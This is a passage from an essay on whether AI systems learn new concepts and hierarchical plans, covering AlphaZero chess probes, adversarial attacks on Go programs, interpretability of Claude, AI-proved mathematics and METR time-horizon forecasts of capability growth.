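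Its concepts are mostly not new, however. GPT-4o had been trained on text about doors and keys before it saw these games, and its instructions included a sample abstract action, "eat", to show how detailed a concept should be. The system also depended on how people described the world to it. When a game's text used the names "open_door" and "closed_door", the system wrote a test that assumed an open door would vanish from the list of objects. The error went away after the researchers described a door as a single object that could be closed or locked, which meant they had supplied much of the concept of a door themselves.

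## Concepts found inside trained systems and in their research

Unlike TheoryCoder-2, most trained systems don't write down their concepts, so researchers have to look for them in a network's internal activity or infer them from its mistakes and discoveries. Game-playing programs that learned only from self-play are good subjects because nobody gave them human ideas about how to play.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

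AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Given a position, its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look further ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had formed the concepts that human players use.

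They used probes, which are much like the decoders that Raiman and colleagues trained on OpenAI Five's memory. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from a network's activity. For the concept "my opponent is threatening checkmate", it works like this:

1. An ordinary computer program labels up to 100,000 positions from human games according to whether the threat exists.
2. The researchers show AlphaZero each position and record the activity of one layer of its network as a list of 16,384 numbers.
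3. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activity.
4. They test the formula on new positions.

The formula has to be simple because a powerful probe could itself compute the threat from the locations of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's input, a raw description of the position. If a probe predicts a concept much more accurately from a later layer than from this input, the network has done much of the computation needed to identify the concept.

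Many human concepts passed the test. Stockfish 8, a strong chess program, scores positions with a hand-written rule, and a probe on AlphaZero's activity accounted for over 75% of the variation in those scores. Probes also detected threats of checkmate, and did so better in later layers. This suggests that the network processes information about the opponent's next move before the search begins. Probes could detect many concepts from about step 32,000 of a million training steps, around when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

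The match with human concepts was not perfect. In the positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's rating of White's chances, White could always capture Black's queen. Stockfish's rule can leave out such captures because its search will find them anyway, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for them. Probes could hardly read some other concepts, mostly about pawns, from the network.

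McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe can't show that the network uses a concept, since the probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later found the direction in AlphaZero's activity that corresponded to a known strategic concept. When they pushed the activity in that direction, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that call for the concept, which is better evidence than a probe provides that the concept affects its play.

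Still, a search for human concepts cannot find any others. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, add that researchers tend to see familiar ideas in networks. Their example is a unit that researchers named the "sentiment neuron", though what it represents probably differs systematically from what people mean by sentiment. Researchers needed a method that did not start from a list of human concepts to find one that AlphaZero had invented.

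### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues developed such a method and used the results to teach some of the world's best players. They describe it in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of their work:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
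2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity z such that v·z was at least as high at every step of the chosen line as in the rejected ones. If the plan was to avoid something, they looked for a direction in which it was lower.
3. They checked whether each candidate concept was teachable, by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and testing it on others. The student had to start out agreeing with the final AlphaZero on less than 20% of the moves. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
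4. They checked whether each remaining concept was new, by measuring whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts remained after filtering. In the teaching stage, students that trained on a concept's positions improved on that concept much more than control students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the concept's positions had something specific in common.

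Four grandmasters then took the test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, first trying to solve four puzzles per concept, then studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally trying new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

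| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but such a mix of gains and losses implies one of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

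It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because the experiment had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have partly learned to look for stranger moves in general, but consider this less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas.

One puzzle shows what "new" means here. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

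Strong players already know how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen, but AlphaZero combines these ideas in new ways and in new situations. Schut and colleagues also observed that it gives less weight than people do to the value of its pieces and more to space and activity. Even if its concepts are only recombinations of familiar ideas, AlphaZero had to learn those ideas through self-play, because it never saw a human game. This is good evidence that an ordinary network can form both basic concepts and new combinations of them through trial and error, at least in a game with fixed rules and almost unlimited practice.

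### Why superhuman Go programs lost to circular groups

Go provides evidence on the other side. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) explains that connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, a rule that beginners learn in minutes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

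The attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot over 90% of the time without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

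Stuart Russell has argued in talks that Go programs never properly learned what a group is. A person can define a group of any size with one recursive rule: a stone belongs to a group if it touches another stone in the group. Russell's general objection to circuits implies that a network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat this rule as often as a large group requires. The network may therefore learn an approximation that works for the groups it usually encounters but fails for a large ring.

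"Never learned" is probably too strong, since a program can't beat professionals without judging most groups correctly. KataGo seems to have a narrower version of the concept than a human beginner has, and researchers disagree about why.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Its developer suggested that this design leads the network to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for larger groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached a professional level of play but still lost to the same trick, and it misjudged rings even on a small board of 11 by 11 points. The convolutional design is therefore not the main cause. A transformer also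 has a fixed number of layers, so the result is consistent with Russell's explanation.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be responsible. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so none of them exploits its mistakes about rings. If so, the network could have learned the full concept, but its training never required it. A more varied set of opponents, like the league that trained AlphaStar, might then solve the problem.

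They tried two defences that provide some of this variety, as well as the new type of network:

| Defence | Wins for a new circular attack (65,536 search steps per move) |
|---|---|
| Start some training games from circular positions | 56% |
| Train in nine rounds against a series of new attackers | 42% |
| Replace the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. Against the undefended KataGo, the original attack had won 82% of games even when KataGo used a million search steps per move. With the first two defences, the programs nearly always beat the attacks they had trained against. But after more training, an attacker could win again with a ring of a slightly different size, or with different stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle because someone who understands the danger can apply the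 same idea to all of them, whereas the programs seem to have learned a series of special cases.

This pattern favours Russell's view but doesn't rule out the explanation based on variety. Nine rounds produced only a few kinds of attack, partly because training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. They also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones because it fails to account for a rule against repeating positions. A faulty concept of a group can't explain that mistake, so these programs must have other weaknesses.

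A more decisive test would give a Go network a component that can repeat one step as many times as necessary. If the network then evaluated rings of every size correctly without special training on them, that would be strong evidence for Russell's view. The same result from an unmodified network after enough varied play would be strong evidence against it.

### Concepts and plans in language models

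Language models learn from human text, so finding human concepts in them is less surprising. Researchers learn more by testing whether a model combines concepts to reach an answer, and whether it plans ahead even though it produces one token at a time.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or rabbits. The researchers traced how features influenced one another, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

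When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas, which then helped activate features for Austin. To check that the model hadn't simply memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals go with Austin, they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Unlike a probe, this intervention provides causal evidence that the model was using "Texas" as an intermediate step, and that the same procedure for finding a capital worked with another state.

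The model also planned ahead when writing verse. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before writing the first word of the second line, then ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though it didn't rhyme. The planned word acted much like a subgoal, and the model wrote the earlier words to reach it.

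So a network can learn to plan towards a subgoal without a built-in upper level. But a line of verse is a very short task, and human poems contain many examples of lines that build towards a rhyme. The researchers also say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples show that the model can work this way but not how often it does.

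In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a transformer could make good predictions without the concept a scientist would expect. They trained it on simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next, and it became extremely accurate. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned something like this law, a little extra training should have let it predict the forces.

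It predicted them badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions, and found a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to extend an orbit without a general idea of force. This has a human precedent in Kepler, who described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them.

This result counts against the idea that accurate prediction always leads to deep concepts. It is weaker evidence against scaling in general. The network was small and trained only to predict orbits, so little in its training favored a law that also covers tides and falling apples. Branwen argued that reusable concepts become the easiest solution when a network has many different problems to solve. Claude's training included a huge variety of texts mentioning Texas, while the orbit network was trained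 only on orbits and KataGo rarely had to defend a ring. All three results fit the idea that a network's concepts become about as general as its training requires. To test this, researchers could train the same network on orbits, tides and falling objects together, and see whether it then learned to predict forces more easily.

### New ideas in AI mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test, because a model may have to go beyond the concepts in its training text, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that language models can. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems, and unlike the agents that put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, they had no complete human proof to follow. But solving an open problem doesn't by itself show that a system invented a concept. To tell whether it did, mathematicians have to compare the proof's ideas with known ones, and they have done this in detail for very few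 of the new results.

The best assessment concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on October 6. The full Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros help determine how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the important zeros, which are complex numbers, have a real part of exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that their real parts stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker version (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

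Number theorists who studied the proof found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł are well placed to recognise the techniques, since some came from their earlier work.

This fits Benson-Tilsen's claim that models mostly work with concepts people have already made, but it also makes the claim less important in practice. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the system instead found hidden connections between old ones. Existing concepts were evidently enough to solve a problem that the people who invented them had failed to solve. A lack of new concepts may therefore limit research by AI systems less than experts would have guessed.

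There seems to be no comparable assessment yet for the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code and also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community confirmed the proof within a day, so mathematicians know that the result is true, but the proof is hard to understand. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

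In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians are trying to understand the proof, and Jack Thorne, for example, discussed it in a Cambridge lecture on December 1 (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Until they have identified its main ideas, nobody can say whether those ideas are new, so the proof is not yet good evidence for either side.

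Even if an idea were new, we would still have to ask who had it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which leaves open how much each contributed earlier. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede recall in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the announcement started a heated dispute about how much people and AI had each contributed.

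De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the quasi-Riemann result, which experts have begun to understand. A proof that nobody understands could still contain a new concept. AlphaZero's chess concepts affected its play before Schut and colleagues extracted them and the grandmasters could learn from them.

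Mathematicians may notice new concepts only as they rework the proofs. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants the field to put less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". At this stage, a concept often turns out to be useful because it shortens a long argument.

Lean code is a practical place to start looking because it states every definition explicitly. Researchers could search the 17 million lines for definitions that do not appear in existing mathematics and that many later steps rely on. Most of these would probably be bookkeeping. Researchers could give the rest to mathematicians or other AI systems and test whether they shorten proofs of unrelated theorems, much as Schut and colleagues tested whether a chess concept helped a student in new positions. If mathematicians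 then used such a definition in their own work, that would be much better evidence of concept creation than the proof alone.

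## How the two ingredients would change the growth of capabilities

Researchers who agree that hierarchical control and concept learning matter can still disagree about how AI will progress. Progress might stall until somebody finds a missing ingredient, continue steadily as partial versions of it accumulate, or speed up because each abstraction makes the next easier to learn. These forecasts imply different growth curves, which we can check against measurements of AI agents' capabilities going back to 2019.

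### Three forecasts

In the plateau-and-jump forecast, today's training lacks something that more computation will not supply. Systems keep improving at tasks they can already do, but make little progress on long or unfamiliar tasks that need the missing ingredient. Once researchers find it, they can add it to systems that have nearly everything else, so performance on many of these tasks rises sharply at once. Byrnes, the clearest supporter of this view, expects a learning algorithm like the cortex's to go from seeming unimportant to far exceeding human ability with little further research. Russell and LeCun also doubt that scaling is enough, but they need not expect a jump, because a replacement for today's methods could take years to mature.

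The steady-growth forecast assumes that models already have weak versions of both ingredients. Better memory, longer reasoning, finer credit assignment and more varied training each add a little, and the gains multiply, so the length of task that agents can handle should keep doubling at regular intervals. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives this view some support. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that much more RL could bring agents to eight-hour software tasks by August 2025, but progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

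In the accelerating-growth forecast, each doubling of the length of tasks that agents can complete should take less time than the one before, because agents build new abstractions from earlier ones. Sutton's OaK design is meant to work this way, building new features from those that have already proved useful. Later doublings may also require less new learning than earlier ones, since a person who can run a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicts accelerating growth too, but its forecast relies heavily on AI systems speeding up AI research.

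### A worked example with levels of hierarchy

Suppose an agent can complete one-hour tasks, and each new level of hierarchy lets it combine ten of the longest tasks it could do before. After n new levels it can handle tasks of 10ⁿ hours, so the growth curve depends only on when the agent gains each level. The table compares a single discovery in the third year, one new level every year, and levels that arrive ever faster, where the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

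| Longest task after | Single discovery | One level a year | Ever faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 1 hour | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 3 years | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 4 years | 10 hours | 10,000 hours | 10 million hours |

A single discovery raises capabilities once, while a steady supply of levels makes them grow exponentially. The last column grows faster than any exponential. The waiting times between its levels (12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and so on) add up to only 60 months, so infinitely many levels would arrive within five years. In practice, something would slow the process first, such as experiments that take weeks to run no matter how clever the researcher is.

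The last two columns are identical for the first two years, so a short record may not be enough to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. The factor of ten is also an assumption, and the benefit of adding a level can vary. In H-JEPA's maze experiments, a third level helped a great deal, but a fourth made results worse.

### How concept learning would act

Concept learning would mainly reduce the data needed for each new skill. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 examples to learn from scratch, but only 1,000 if the agent already has the right concepts. A million examples would be enough for 1,000 skills instead of 100. The agent could do more kinds of tasks, though not necessarily longer ones. This would matter most for skills with few examples, such as following the unwritten habits of a particular company, and least for programming, where examples are plentiful.

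A fixed tenfold reduction in the data needed per skill makes the agent learn ten times as fast from then on, but its learning keeps speeding up only if the reductions build on one another. Suppose each skill reduces the data needed for the next by 1%. Data that would have been enough for 50 skills without these reductions is now enough for about 69, and data for 90 is enough for about 229. By that point, a new skill takes a tenth as much data as the first.

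The amount of experience an agent needs to learn a new task can't fall forever, because even a well-prepared learner needs some information about what is new in the task. If it stops falling at a tenth of the original amount, learning stops accelerating and continues at ten times its initial speed. So concepts that build on one another could make capabilities grow faster and faster for a while, then at a steady rate.

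### Why a late discovery could bring a bigger jump

AI companies keep adding computing power whether or not their methods are the best possible. If researchers find a missing ingredient late, they can use it at full scale almost immediately, whereas its effects would have grown gradually with the hardware if they had found it years earlier.

A later discovery produces a bigger improvement in the agent itself only if the new method increases how much ability the agent gains from additional computation. Suppose that with current methods an agent gains one point of ability each time computation grows tenfold. A new method that gets the same results with a hundredth of the computation adds two points, whether researchers find it early or late. But if a new method lets the agent gain two points for each tenfold increase, switching to it raises ability from 2 to 4 with 100 units of computation,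 and from 6 to 12 with a million units.

More hardware also lets a lab run more copies of an agent. If a human-level agent needs ten chips, a lab with 1,000 chips can run 100 agents, and a lab with a million chips can run 100,000. With that many copies, even a discovery that didn't make each agent much better could have a large effect on the world very quickly.

The usual reply is that first versions of an idea work poorly. If a method's eventual 100-fold saving arrives as five improvements of about 2.5 times each, six months apart, its effects are spread over at least two years and look like steady growth. The history of hierarchical reinforcement learning fits this reply. Researchers have had working versions since the 1990s, and none caused a sudden rise in general ability. Javed expects OaK to perform worse than current methods at first.

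A single training run can be very fast once a method works, but developing the method can take years. Supporters of the jump forecast can cite AlphaZero, which went from random moves to superhuman chess within a day of training. But it came after TD-Gammon, which had learned backgammon by self-play in the early 1990s, and after DeepMind had spent years on AlphaGo. AlphaZero also had a perfect test of success. Its fast training is therefore not evidence that a new method will work well as soon as somebody thinks of it.

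### METR's record of longer tasks

The best-known data on growth comes from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. For each AI, METR fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to match the AI's results. Each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes it zero.

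METR wants long tasks to have parts that depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. Time horizons are therefore a reasonable test of the ability that hierarchy is supposed to provide, although an agent could gain that ability another way.

Horizons have grown faster in recent years. The first three rows below use Greenblatt's figures. The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

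| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 times | 23 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 20 months |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 15 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 months |

In the worked example, this would mean that a new level used to take almost two years to arrive and now takes one year. Continuing acceleration could explain these figures, but so could a single change to a faster steady rate around 2024.

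Forecasters have made errors in both directions. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the last column of the worked example. *AI 2027* also predicted early progress that was too fast. A reader of tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached four-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25-minute tasks that August.

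On the other side, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a January forecast that proved too slow. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for some recent speed-up. Faisal reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours.

The exact horizons are uncertain, but the growth rate seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

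### Equal multipliers are not equally hard

The worked example treats every tenfold increase as the same achievement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), and estimated from the data how quickly difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

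The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could extend an agent's horizon across this range and make the agent appear to have gained a whole level of hierarchy.

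This doesn't explain away the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. They also scored each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, those scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability, even where the minutes are misleading.

Nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond about 30 hours, where the tasks in this data end. It might be flat again, in which case a small improvement would take agents from week-long tasks to month-long ones, and steady underlying progress could look like a jump. Or it might become steep, because longer projects require some ability that shorter ones do not, and the same rate of progress could look like a plateau.

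### Random slips or missing abilities

Toby Ord's analysis of METR's data offers a simple explanation of growing horizons. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% horizon. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. An agent therefore needs no new level of control to handle tasks twice as long, only half as many mistakes that it can't recover from. Ord also noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than this formula implies, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

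The formula fits AI agents only roughly. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A bigger problem is that GPT-5 tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. METR normally runs each task six times, and among tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and another third never. If each of these tasks were a coin toss, it would succeed every time or fail every time on only about 3% of them.

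Across all the AIs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts at a task had the same result every time, while a model with independent attempts predicted about 60%. Most failures therefore seem to depend on the task rather than on bad luck. An agent might lack a piece of knowledge, a concept or a way of planning that one task requires but another of the same length does not.

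METR's trend could be smooth even if agents acquire each ability suddenly. If each ability unlocks a different group of tasks and there are enough groups, the average still rises smoothly. The trend is much harder to reconcile with a single missing ingredient that all tasks beyond a certain length require, because progress should then have stopped at that length and later resumed across the whole suite.

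### Why the yardstick is failing

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By early 2026, the best models could do nearly everything in the original suite. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with either slow growth or a dramatic jump. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

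The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a new suite with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Measuring human performance on such tasks is expensive, and Faisal notes that most of the human times are now estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, recent growth will look faster than it was.

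Models also did better on some kinds of work in the new suite than on others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar".

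Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much wider in ordinary work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do tasks that come up inside the companies. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolations predicted.

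The size of this gap is uncertain, because the longer horizons are estimated from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR, and four months is a short time to measure growth over. As in Epoch AI's tests, missing background knowledge may explain part of the gap. Still, if Naam is even roughly right, METR's trend on well-defined tasks is weak evidence about growth on other tasks. Agents could be improving exponentially at software while barely improving at work whose results are hard to check. An ingredient that helped them learn good judgment from a few examples could then still produce a jump in that kind of work.

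### Other explanations for faster growth

The doubling time has fallen, but better abstractions are not necessarily the reason. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes an earlier speed-up to reasoning models, which came from a discovery about training. That discovery made the trend steeper instead of producing one large step, a result between the jump and steady-growth forecasts. The essay suggests that continual learning could have a similar effect.

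Ord's second analysis casts doubt on how much further this kind of RL can go. It compares two charts of how OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored on a maths contest. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when o1 used 100 times as much computation to think about each answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL training. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL.

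Part of the reason is that a long attempt may be marked only once, as right or wrong. Ord estimates that, for the same computation, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-token prediction. Subgoals could help, since checking ten of them separately gives up to ten marks instead of one, but that closes only a small part of the gap.

Early increases in RL added little to the total computation used for training because companies began with so little RL. By 2025, however, xAI appeared to be using about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord concluded that the gains requiring little extra computation were nearly over and that progress from adding computation would slow.

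If RL scaling did slow, other improvements more than made up for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's models were improving. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimate was about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This doesn't refute Ord's estimate, which came from one contest and concerned one way of using computation. Companies may have found more efficient training methods, trained larger models or let models think for longer.

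METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This explanation predicts the same curve as compounding abstractions. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, doubling times can keep shrinking even if no agent learns new concepts more easily than its predecessor. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this feedback leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each speed-up will cause another, but METR has so far measured only one. AI researchers might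 also discover a missing ingredient, which could cause a jump in the middle of accelerating growth.

### Jumps on ARC, and what the record rules out

The most sudden gains were on the ARC benchmarks, first with o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and then on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months.

Percentages exaggerate such jumps. If an agent scores 1% and its odds of success grow tenfold with each generation, its next three scores will be about 9%, 50% and 91%. The rise looks sudden in the middle although the odds grew at a constant rate. Test designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark nearly always start near zero.

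Converting ARC-AGI-3 scores into odds is crude, because the scores also depend on how many moves an agent makes. The odds grew about 17-fold from March to July, 20-fold from July to September and 2.6-fold from September to November, so the gain from July to September still looks unusually fast. Time horizons on software tasks showed no comparable jump, so whatever caused the ARC-AGI-3 gain did not improve every capability as suddenly.

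Agents progressed from minute-long tasks to tasks of many hours without a plateau, at least where a computer can check the result. This record counts most strongly against the view that they needed one undiscovered ingredient to get there. It also counts against the original pace of *AI 2027* and a fixed doubling time of seven months. It doesn't rule out a plateau at projects that last months, or a jump in performance on work that depends on judgment, because METR has too few measurements of either.

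The record of capability growth is still too short to distinguish steady growth at a new, faster rate from the beginning of acceleration. A longer record would help, but it would not show whether abstractions were the cause. To find out, researchers could teach one agent a long series of unfamiliar skills without changing its design, training method or computing budget, and measure how much experience each skill requires. If skills of equal difficulty required less and less experience, the agent's earlier learning would be making later learning easier, and faster AI research could not be the explanation.
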